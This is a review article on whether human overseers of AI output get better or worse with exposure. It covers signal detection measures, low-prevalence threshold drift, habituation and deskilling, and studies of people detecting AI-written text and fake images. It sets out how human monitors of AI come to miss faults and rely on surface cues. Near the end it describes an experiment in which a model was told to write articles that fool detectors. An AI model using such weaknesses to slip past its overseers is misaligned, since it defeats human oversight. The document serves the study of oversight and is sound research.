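# Do human overseers get better or worse at judging AI output with repeated exposure?

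## What overseers judge and how to tell whether they improve

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what AI systems produce or propose to do. Some of this work is paid and repetitive, such as comparing pairs of chatbot answers all day or scoring summaries against a checklist. Ordinary users do much of it when they decide whether to believe an answer, as do programmers when they approve the commands a coding assistant proposes to run on their machines. Formal oversight roles usually go to experts in the subject matter or specialists in spotting AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). An overseer, or judge, is anyone who decides whether an AI output is good, correct, safe or machine-made. Exposure is the number of AI outputs an overseer has already seen or judged, whether in one sitting or over months.

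Whether exposure makes overseers better has no single answer, because it can change several things about a person at once. Someone who has read five thousand chatbot answers may have become more skilled, for example by learning what an invented citation looks like. They may also want stronger evidence before objecting, since most of those answers were fine. They may read less of each answer and feel surer of every verdict. An employer who notices only that this reviewer approves more answers than last year cannot tell which of these changes happened.

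### What the judge is asked to do

Studies of overseers use four kinds of task. In an authorship task, the overseer guesses whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and the experimenter can score every guess because they know the answer. In a correctness task, the overseer decides whether code works, a diagnosis fits or a claim is true. A right answer exists, but an expert may need hours to find it. In a preference task, the overseer says which output is better, and often the only standard is their own taste. In an approval task, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by issuing commands or operating other software) asks permission to do something, such as delete a folder or send an email, and the overseer has to predict what will happen. Overseers may discover a wrong approval within minutes, but they seldom discover a wrong refusal.

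Skill at one of these tasks need not carry over to another. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave 99 Polish students one dialogue each about exercise and mental health. A language model had written an accurate version, a mildly pseudoscientific one and a wildly pseudoscientific one. About 62% of the students recognised that an AI was involved. On average, they found the dialogues about as credible as did the students who thought two humans were talking (4.11 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale). The students could still judge content, rating the accurate version at 5.30 and the pseudoscientific ones at 3.73 and 3.36. The study is small, with 33 readers per version, and the averages for the two groups combine good and bad dialogues, so it doesn't show whether the students who spotted the AI were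 any better at telling sound advice from nonsense.

Judging how good a text is and judging who wrote it are also different skills. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, showed 144 students at Japanese universities a mixture of haiku by people and by six language models. High marks for fluency, coherence and poetic quality predicted that a student would call a poem human, but not that the student would be right. Readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the machine's prose easier to read, but assumed that the more readable text was the human one. Skill at judging prose could therefore make a reader worse at identifying the author.

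A judge can form a preference without checking anything. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two ways of having annotators evaluate outputs, scoring one against a list of criteria and choosing between two. Choosing took a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for scoring, and recovered the intended order of quality better. The experimenters then rewrote the weaker outputs to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the original choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Length is a surface cue, an easily seen feature that stands in for a check of the substance. Practice at choosing could make a judge more sensitive to length as easily as to quality.

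AI companies use judges' preferences to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers. AI systems supply some of the preferences, but the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is not public. Judges often pick an answer that is better than the alternative but still not correct. Lambert also points out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning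 treats rewards as stable, whereas people's preferences drift. He lists how repetitive labelling shifts labellers' preferences among the field's open questions.

### Sensitivity and threshold

When each output is definitely good or bad, two rates describe a judge's accuracy. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the judge flags. Neither means much alone, since a judge who flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

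Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, combines the two. Suppose every output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Bad outputs raise more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that bad and good outputs raise, in units of the spread around each average. The threshold, written c, is the level at which the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If both kinds of output have the same bell-shaped spread, the two rates are enough to estimate both quantities, with the standard formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out:

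d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who flags good and bad outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero. A higher c means the judge is less inclined to flag outputs.

A hypothetical reviewer at first catches 60% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. Some months later, the reviewer catches 40% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 9% of good ones. If 5% of outputs are bad, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 bad ones and 950 good ones.

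| | At first | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Bad outputs that pass | 20 | 30 |
| Good outputs wrongly flagged | 190 | about 86 |
| Overall accuracy | 79% | about 88% |

Accuracy has risen by nine points, but sensitivity has not changed. The reviewer tells good outputs from bad exactly as well as before and is less likely to object, so 50% more bad outputs now get through. A manager who tracked only accuracy would mistake this for better judgment, even though a reviewer who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would score 95%. The change adds ten misses and removes about 104 false alarms, so it is an improvement only if a miss does less than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

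In practice, rarity alone is enough to shift thresholds in this way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. When targets were rare, searchers' thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower, but there is little doubt about the direction. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no sign of being immune. The shift was larger when people received outcome feedback, which told them after each judgement whether they were right. This is probably because, when almost everything is harmless, nearly all the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct.

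Adding more judges does not necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If three judges are each independently right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. The size of the effect may be different for essays or code. But as an AI system improves, its faults become rarer, and overseers may miss many of them, as the students did with rare cancerous cells.

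Researchers can calculate d′ only when there is a known right answer, so they can't use it to score pure preferences. For those, they measure agreement, either between judges or within one judge who sees the same item twice. Agreement is a poor substitute because a judge who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Measuring d′ also requires many bad outputs. If a batch has only 50 bad outputs, a measured catch rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 74%, so a single batch could easily hide a real decline or suggest one that never happened.

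d′ also does not separate skill from effort. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task and lists lapses of attention, weak motivation and poor training among the things that stop overseers noticing a fault. A reviewer who skims will have a lower d′ even if they know as much as ever. Shortening the shift or paying more for each caught fault is one way to tell the two apart, because either change should quickly restore lost effort but not lost skill. Habituation, the weakening of a response with repeated exposure, is at first a loss of effort.

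Calibration, a separate measure, is how closely judges' confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct. Measuring calibration requires asking judges for a probability, not just a yes or no. Epping and colleagues did this in a second experiment on a commercial labelling platform, then used items with known answers to correct the labellers' systematic errors. Judges can become better calibrated without catching more faults, by learning which of their verdicts are guesses.

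### Four effects of repeated use

These measures describe a change in a judge but do not show that exposure caused it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) give the clearest account so far of what would show this. They consider people such as physicians who make a long series of yes-or-no decisions. An algorithm may recommend an answer each time, but the human decides.

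Y is the average quality of the outcome at the t-th decision. The first entry in the brackets is the person's history before that decision, and the second is the decision itself, with 1 for help from the algorithm and 0 for none. Each of the four effects is a comparison between two such situations.

| Effect | What it compares at decision t | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Help on every decision so far, against no help ever | Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) |
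| Immediate (δ) | Help for the first time now, against no help ever | Y(0…0, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) |
| Habituation (Δ) | Help on every decision so far, against help for the first time now | Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 1) |
| Skilling (λ) | Help until now and then none, against no help ever | Y(1…1, 0) − Y(0…0, 0) |

The immediate effect and the habituation effect add up to the global effect, τ = δ + Δ, because the term Y(0…0, 1) cancels. Suppose that at their hundredth case, doctors who have never had help are right 70% of the time, and doctors who get help for the first time that day are right 80% of the time. Doctors who have had help all along are right 74% of the time, and doctors who had it for 99 cases and then lost it are right 66% of the time. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −6 and the global effect is +4. The skilling effect is −4, usually called deskilling. If a trial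 reported only the global effect, readers would see that the tool was modestly useful but not that most of its initial benefit had worn off.

The opposite pattern, an early loss that goes away with exposure, would call for a training period before people use the tool on real cases. Wang and Baiocchi caution that the signs alone may not explain why a pattern occurs. A fading benefit might mean that people have begun to accept every recommendation, or that they have grown tired of the tool and ignore it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires interviews or a closer look at the decisions.

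The definitions also separate habituation from the mere passage of time. On the first day nobody has a history, so habituation is zero, and the change in the global effect since then is

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

The bracketed part covers everything that would have changed the algorithm's usefulness even without repeated exposure to it, such as doctors' growing general experience, shifts in the mix of patients, and bed shortages. Only Δₜ comes from the repeated exposure.

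To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial they call a stepped double wedge. Some participants always have help and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at staggered dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates. With five periods, this makes ten schedules. In the third period, for example, the researcher estimates habituation by comparing people who have had help from the start with people who first get it that day. Comparing people who lose help that day with people who have never had it gives the skilling effect. Everyone in a comparison works in the same period, so general trends affect both groups alike.

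A common alternative is to decide at random, case by case, whether to show the recommendation. If people adapt, this design can't measure the effect of full exposure, because every participant has seen recommendations on some cases and not on others. Under Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model of growing deference, if an algorithm is right 80% of the time and full exposure would raise agreement with it by 20 points, a long case-by-case trial that showed it on half the cases would understate its average benefit by six percentage points. The double wedge needs more participants because it spreads them over many schedules. In their simulations of that model, it gave the smaller overall error only above roughly 175 participants when exposure had a strong influence, and above about 3,700 when the influence was weak.

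Their framework assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision, which leaves out chatbots that write at length and adapt to their users. It also fits some overseers better than others, because a person whose whole job is to grade AI output could not do that job without the AI. For these graders, the comparison used for habituation is more useful. Two people judge the same batch on the same day, one after judging thousands of outputs and the other on their first shift, with random assignment determining who gets the earlier exposure.

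Very few researchers have run such a comparison. Wang and Baiocchi searched for randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. An AI tool did the first screening, and one of them checked the data by hand. They found 274 trials. In every trial, at least some participants used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or persisted after it was removed. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions. The median participant made 28 decisions, fewer than many paid annotators make in a morning.

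### Veterans, novices and random assignment

Most claims about experienced overseers therefore rest on weaker designs. The easiest is a cross-sectional comparison, which tests veterans and novices once. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which reviews earlier research, people who use language models daily for writing recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, while readers in general score near chance. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) studied the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine's replies from a person's, and found that neither sensitivity nor threshold varied with how much the interrogators said they used chatbots. Both results may be right, since the texts and tasks differ. But even if they agreed, they could not show that exposure had produced the skill. People who already judge prose well may be more likely to take up writing with chatbots.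 Labelling companies dismiss inaccurate workers, and bored ones leave, so the remaining veterans can outperform novices even if none of them improved. Veterans also learned on older models, whose output had different patterns.

Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, which removes fixed differences between them, but other things can change in the meantime. If the model under review improves between spring and autumn, a falling catch rate may mean only that its remaining mistakes are harder to see. Adding the same set of outputs, known as anchor items, to every batch guards against this, provided the judges do not come to recognise them. Dropout is another problem, since those who stay to the end may be the ones who were coping. People also improve at nearly any task as they get used to it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested 290 people on a word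 puzzle with different kinds of AI help, and sensitivity rose between the first and second halves of the session in every group, including the one with no AI. Without that group, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the AI help.

Random assignment deals with these problems because chance alone decides who gets the exposure and both groups are studied over the same period. But the evidence depends on what the experimenter randomises. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* randomly assigned readers to receive feedback or none. Both groups read AI texts, so comparing them gives good evidence about the effect of feedback but little about the effect of reading alone. Randomised experiments also tend to be short because participants have to be paid, and a tendency to approve by habit may take weeks to form. The evidence on exposure that long comes mostly from workplace records,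 where nobody assigned anything at random.

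## Readers guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text

Guessing authorship is a convenient task for studying practice, because readers can find out after each guess whether they were right. Professional graders of chatbot answers rarely get feedback that quick or certain. If readers didn't improve even with this feedback, that would suggest graders may not improve either, but any improvement might not carry over to grading.

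### The Czech experiment

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran the strongest experiment of this kind on text, reported in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (preprinted as *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*). They took 672 passages from a collection of Czech writing that ranges from blogs and novels to transcribed speech. They gave the first 500 words of each to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructed it to continue in the same manner and style. Readers then saw about 100 words of the continuation beside about 100 words of what the author had written next.

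The 254 readers were native speakers with a mean age of 24, and nearly all had a university degree. Each judged 17 randomly chosen scored pairs and three more pairs that served as attention checks. For every pair, they said which text was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers were randomly assigned to see either the correct labels after each pair or only a summary of their results at the end. Neither group received hints about what to look for.

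Readers with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4 to 67.8), and readers without it were right 55.4% of the time (52.0 to 58.7). A shift in threshold can't explain the difference, because every pair contained exactly one machine text and a reader gained nothing by becoming more suspicious of both. For a choice between two items, d′ is √2 × z(share correct), which gives 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. Both are well below the 1.09 of the hypothetical reviewer whose threshold drifted.

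The difference in accuracy between readers with and without feedback emerged during the session. With feedback, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 0.053 per trial, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the chance of a right answer. Without feedback, the log-odds changed by −0.012 per trial, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose a reader with feedback starts at 55%, a log-odds of 0.20. Sixteen more pairs add 16 × 0.053 = 0.85, which brings the log-odds to 1.05, or 74%. At the ninth pair, halfway through, this reader would be at 65%, the same as the group's observed average. The confidence interval for the slope is wide, however, and gives a final figure between 65% and 81%. The real curve is also jagged, and the feedback group is consistently ahead only in the second half. Milička and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group and did not test whether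 the two slopes differ. The difference between them is 0.065, nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The readers without feedback show the effect of exposure alone. They read as many machine texts as the others but did not improve. In both groups, people who often used AI did no better than people who rarely did. Twenty pairs is a small number, so readers might still learn from exposure more slowly.

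### Confident mistakes

Readers without feedback were wrong most often when they felt surest. At the top of the seven-point confidence scale, fewer than half of their answers were right, which is worse than chance. Their odds of being right fell by about 13% with each extra point of confidence. Readers with feedback were mostly right when they were very confident. Feedback changed which answers readers felt sure about, but average confidence was almost the same in the two groups (4.2 and 4.3).

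A few readers without feedback were consistently wrong. Someone who can't tell two texts apart will be right about half the time, so these readers could apparently tell the texts apart but swapped the labels. Nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern, presumably because readers who are repeatedly told they are wrong change their approach.

Readers tended to take the easier text for the human one, which led to many of their errors because both groups found the human text easier in only about 30% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times higher when the human text was the easier one. With feedback they were 3.4 times higher, so the habit was weaker but still present. A reader who always picked the harder text as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average. That reader would have needed to learn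 only one surface cue, the smoothness of GPT-4o's prose under one particular prompt, and the next model may not write the same way.

Readers also expected machine prose to resemble an official report. To test this, the researchers scored every text on eight dimensions of style that linguists had developed for Czech. Readers without feedback did better when the machine's continuation was more static than the human author's (many nouns, few verbs), more formal, more tightly connected or more varied in its themes. In those cases GPT-4o's text matched their expectation. The same expectation misled them when GPT-4o wrote lively dialogue or when the human author's prose was stiff.

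These links were mostly weaker in the feedback group, and Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback taught people to stop relying on such stereotypes. The estimate for formality was −0.33 without feedback and −0.28 with it. Only the first was statistically significant, but the two are so close that they give little reason to think the belief about formality had changed.

### The Real or Fake Text game

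*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), an older and much larger study, turned detection into a game for students on an AI course at the University of Pennsylvania. All the players received feedback, but many did not improve. Most of the machine text came from versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose prose often contradicted itself, so the scores are out of date, though the pattern of learning is still of interest.

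Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The first sentence was always human, and players had to say when a machine had taken over. They earned five points for identifying the exact boundary, lost one of those points for each sentence they were late, down to a minimum of zero, and earned nothing for guessing early. After every round, they saw whether a person or a machine had written each sentence. In the 21,646 judgements that Dugan and colleagues analysed, players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

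The players came from two sections of the course, Group A and Group B. Students in Group A received a fixed amount of extra credit for half an hour of play. Students in Group B earned credit in proportion to their points and also received a detailed guide with a list of typical machine errors, annotated examples and common pitfalls. Scores rose with the number of rounds played in Group B (a correlation of 0.42) but not in Group A (−0.06).

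Like the Czech readers with feedback, Group A students saw the right answer after every guess, but they showed no learning. Group B's improvement could have come from the guide or the credit, since everyone in the group had both. It could also have come from practice, because Group B students made an average of 148 judgements each and Group A students 46. The study also does not describe assigning students to the two sections at random. In the exit survey, the best predictor of a player's score was whether they had read the guide. This suggests that instruction helped, but the link was slight, and keen students are more likely to read a guide. Group B's overall average was 2.13 points per round, only a little higher than Group A's 1.97.

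Some players became better at earning points without becoming better at detection. They noticed that a guess that was too late still earned some points, while one that was too early earned none. If boundaries fall evenly across the passage, a player who calls every passage entirely human earns 1.5 points a round without reading the text, against 1.31 for random guessing. Answering "entirely human" also let players skip the question about their reasons, and many began doing it partway through. The researchers removed every run of five or more identical answers, 3,694 in all, and 61 of the 241 players lost at least one judgement this way. Group B's credit depended on total points, so students could also earn more credit by playing more rounds.

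Players also got faster over time, even though they scored higher on the rounds where they took longer. Dugan and colleagues did not determine how much of the added speed came from skill and how much from boredom. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), people rated short news items on sliders. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items, then fell after about 30 as they increasingly answered "fake", which hints at fatigue.

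This result deserves little weight. About 98% of the items were machine-written, and the reported sample figures seem inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, an average of about 2.2 each, but also say that every participant judged at least five items. Whatever the true figures, few people can have reached item 30, and those who did may have been unusual from the start.

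### Why feedback was enough for the Czech readers

*RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot of its game in which paid crowd workers saw the true boundary between human and machine text after every round, but improved little or not at all over ten rounds. The most obvious possible explanation is low motivation. The workers earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so anyone who only wanted to finish had no reason to study the answers. About a quarter of them failed an attention check that told them which button to press.

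But the Czech readers weren't paid for accuracy either. They were volunteers and students, some of whom took part for course credit. The researchers dropped 33 of the original 291 for failing attention checks, so the rest were at least reading. Attention may be necessary for learning from feedback, and money is one way to get it, but the Czech result shows that a reward for right answers isn't always needed. None of these text experiments varied the reward alone.

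The tasks also differed. Czech readers could compare two labelled passages, shown side by side, that continued the same story. Players of the game had less to compare, because they saw only one passage and then learned where the machine had started. Their score was also less reliable feedback, since a player could correctly sense that something was wrong and still earn no points by guessing one sentence too early.

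The Czech machine texts were also more uniform than those in the game. They all came from one model with one prompt and randomness set to zero, and they shared a smoothness that most readers had been misinterpreting. The game mixed several models, four genres and different amounts of randomness, and the useful signs varied. In recipes, players often caught failures of common sense, such as a nonsensical step. In stories they more often saw irrelevant sentences, and in news, generic ones. Players who named a common-sense error, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction scored above 2.5 points on average, while players who blamed the grammar scored 1.78. Players who are told only that they were wrong don't learn which of these signs to use next time, but a guide can list them.

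Feedback alone should then be enough when the machine's outputs share one tell-tale sign, but people should need instruction when the signs vary. No experiment on text has tested this directly, and it may not explain every result. Milička and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which immediate feedback did not improve people's judgments of job applications and of dating and Airbnb profiles, but the study's description of the feedback was too brief to show why.

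### Short lessons before the task

Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested brief instruction in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They asked crowd workers in the United States whether a person or a machine had written each of five short texts, which were all stories, all news articles or all recipes. Workers without training were right 57.9% of the time on texts by GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, on texts by its 2020 successor, GPT-3. They also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, sometimes taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and sometimes as a sign of a machine.

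Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new workers one of three lessons before the GPT-3 task. One group read instructions to watch for repetition and factual errors and to ignore grammar, spelling and style. A second group practised on three example texts, with the answer and an explanation after each. The third group practised on three pairs of texts, each with a human text and a machine text that shared the same opening, and received the same explanations.

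The table averages the results over the three kinds of text. The false-alarm rates follow from how often workers answered "human", given that people wrote half the texts.

| Lesson | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Pairs | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

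Only the lesson with examples produced a significant gain in accuracy, and even that gain was not significant within stories, news or recipes alone. The examples and the paired lesson both raised the share of machine texts that workers caught by the same amount, about 14 points. False alarms, where workers labeled a human text "machine", rose by four points after the examples and ten points after the paired lesson, so workers given the paired lesson had mostly become readier to say "machine". In signal detection terms, d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, rose from roughly zero to 0.27 with examples and to 0.13 with pairs, while the threshold for saying "machine" fell in both groups.

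With examples, the share of answers marked "definitely" rose by 14 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only five. Comments about a text's content rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons workers gave, while comments about its form fell from 47% to 33%. The lesson led workers to pay more attention to content, which was sensible, but GPT-3's content was apparently good enough that this helped only a little. Each worker judged just five texts after the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether they would have improved further with practice.

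### Feedback and instruction with images

Studies of fake images have done more than studies of text to separate the effects of feedback from those of instruction. In the largest, *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), people learned quickly from feedback alone. The researchers built a neural network that removes an object from a photograph and fills in the background. Visitors to their website saw two photographs, guessed which one had been altered, and then saw the answer. The site collected 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses. Among people who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first pair to 88% on the tenth, after about 75 seconds of practice, and then levelled off.

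The website chose the pictures for each guess at random, so the rise does not come from easier pictures appearing later. The rise also remained when the analysis compared each person only with themselves. But every visitor received feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of getting used to the task. Getting used to a task can raise scores by itself, as Benk and Miller saw in their word puzzles. The untouched photographs came from a standard research collection, while the altered ones began as visitors' own uploads, so some people may have learned to recognise the collection.

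The same network made all the altered pictures with the same kind of edit, so Groh and colleagues limit their conclusion to images from their own system.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, gave people a similar amount of feedback on a much more varied set of pictures, and it had no effect. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short trainings or to none, then asked everyone to sort ten AI-generated and five real images. The fakes included viral pictures, Midjourney creations and images the team made with DALL-E 3. In the feedback training, participants judged ten images, half of them fake, and were told after each guess whether it was correct. Another training used only text to describe five kinds of visual error, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows. A third added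 an example picture to each description. The other two were a timed game of spotting errors and a short explanation of how image generators work.

| Training | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly called fake | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 68.0 |
| Feedback only | 60.0% | 15.7% | 74.2 |
| Tips in words | 68.8% | 17.0% | 72.8 |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3% | 20.0% | 72.4 |
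| Error-spotting game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 68.2 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 16.0% | 67.8 |

Only the two sets of tips raised the catch rate significantly. People who had practised with feedback caught slightly fewer fakes than people with no training and felt more confident than any other group, though the rise in confidence was not quite statistically significant. They had practised on the same fakes that illustrated the most successful tips, but got no explanation of what was wrong with each picture.

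These results fit the idea that feedback is enough when there is one sign to find, but that people need to be told the signs when there are many. They don't prove it, since the two studies also differ in their tasks and volunteers. Groh's visitors compared two pictures at a time, as the Czech readers compared two texts, while participants in Geissler and colleagues' study judged each picture alone.

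The illustrated tips may have helped partly by making people more willing to call an image fake. The false-alarm rate was four points higher than in the untrained group. Geissler and colleagues conclude that none of their trainings made people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test for "no meaningful change" was inconclusive for every training, which leaves a modest rise in suspicion possible. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025) gives a stronger reason to worry about this. It randomly assigned 184 people to a trained or an untrained group. The trained group improved by 3.7 percentage points and finished 2.8 points ahead of the untrained group, but its members got better at spotting synthetic faces and worse at recognising real ones.

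People do not seem to need a natural talent for recognising faces to learn to spot artificial ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) compared ordinary people with "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Untrained super-recognisers scored around chance. Untrained ordinary viewers scored below chance because they mistook artificial faces for real ones, much as the Czech readers mistook smoother prose for human writing. New groups of super-recognisers and ordinary viewers took a lesson that pointed out flaws and gave feedback on each practice trial. Both groups did better than their untrained counterparts, by a similar margin. Because the lesson combined instruction with feedback, it is unclear which of them mattered.

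### Whether the gains last

Geissler and colleagues also ran the best test of whether such gains last. Two weeks later, they invited everyone back to judge 15 new images, and 764 people took part. The group given illustrated tips caught 68.4% of fakes, compared with 63.5% in the untrained group. Its lead had shrunk from 13 points to five and was no longer statistically significant. The lead of the group given written tips fell from 7.5 points to 4.5, which was also not significant.

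With only about 130 people left in each group, a real difference of five points could easily fail to reach significance. The benefit of the tips may have disappeared completely, or a third or more of it may have survived. One short lesson does not seem to keep its full effect for two weeks. The untrained group also provides a small test of exposure alone. Its members judged 15 images without feedback in the first session and did not do significantly better in the second.

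The benefit of feedback on particular items can fade much sooner. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 crowd workers judged 40 videos, half of them with a faked face, voice or both, and learned the right answer after each one. When they judged the same videos again in a new order, accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0%. With a second set of 40 videos, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%.

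| | First set, first time | First set, again | Second set, first time | Second set, again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.3% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Fakes caught | 51.1% | 61.2% | 46.6% | 61.4% |
| Real videos wrongly called fake | 24.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.1% |

People caught more fakes the second time without mistaking more real videos for fakes, so their sensitivity had improved, at least for these videos. Some of that gain must have come from remembering the answers, though participants remembered them poorly, since between 18% and 20% of the judgements that were right the first time were wrong the second time. Participants' confidence ratings were about 12 points higher than their accuracy. Every participant received feedback, so Hashmi and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of seeing the videos again.

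The design allows a rough test of whether the skill carried over to new material. Everyone finished both rounds of the first set before starting the second, so by then they had made 80 judgements with feedback. They were right 59.5% of the time on their first look at the new videos, down from 63.3% when they began. The second set had more varied lighting, backgrounds and picture quality, so it may have been harder. Still, if feedback on 80 judgements had taught much general skill, it should have shown up in these results.

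There is no evidence on whether gains in judging written text last. Neither Milička and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues retested their readers on a later day, or trained them on one model's prose and tested them on another's. The tips from Geissler and colleagues did help with fakes from several image generators, although most of the example pictures came from one. But those generators dated from roughly the same period, and advice to count fingers helps only while generators get fingers wrong. Clark's untrained workers did better than chance on GPT-2 text but not on GPT-3 text, and many still expected machine text to be full of bad grammar. Readers who have learned to expect smoother prose from machines could be misled in the same way when models change, and they might not notice without new feedback.

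## People who use chatbots every day as detectors of AI writing

Among the Czech readers, people who often used AI were no better at recognising its prose than people who rarely did. A study of freelance writers and editors seems to conflict with this. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks …*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported that five people who used chatbots in their writing work could identify AI-written articles almost without error, although nobody had trained them.

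### Five rounds of sixty articles

Russell and colleagues hired readers on the freelancing site Upwork to judge whether each of 300 English non-fiction articles was written by a person or by AI. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. For each of these, a language model wrote an article of similar length from the same title and subtitle. Readers saw one article at a time, without its title, in rounds of 60. They gave their judgment, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted passages that informed their judgment and wrote a paragraph explaining it. They earned about $2 an article and never learned which of their judgments were right.

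Only the first round, which used articles by GPT-4o, compared readers with different levels of experience with language models. The four readers with little or no experience of using them for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. The five heavy users caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged between 3% and 4%. This corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.1 for the inexperienced readers and above 3 for the heavy users. The Czech readers with feedback reached 0.55, though on 100-word passages, not whole articles. The inexperienced readers did not know how badly they were doing, and their average confidence was 4.03, compared with 4.39 for the heavy users.

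Only the five heavy users continued to the later rounds, which used harder material. In round two, the articles came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In round three, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. Round four used o1-Pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers and was released during the study. Before round five, Russell and colleagues paid each reader $45 for a list of the clues they looked for and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that would fool anyone who used the guidebook, which they call humanization.

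The table gives each reader's catch rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets, both in per cent.

| AI articles written by | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 (3) | 97 (0) | 87 (7) | 90 (7) | 93 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80 (30) | 100 (0) | 97 (13) | 93 (7) | 100 (0) |
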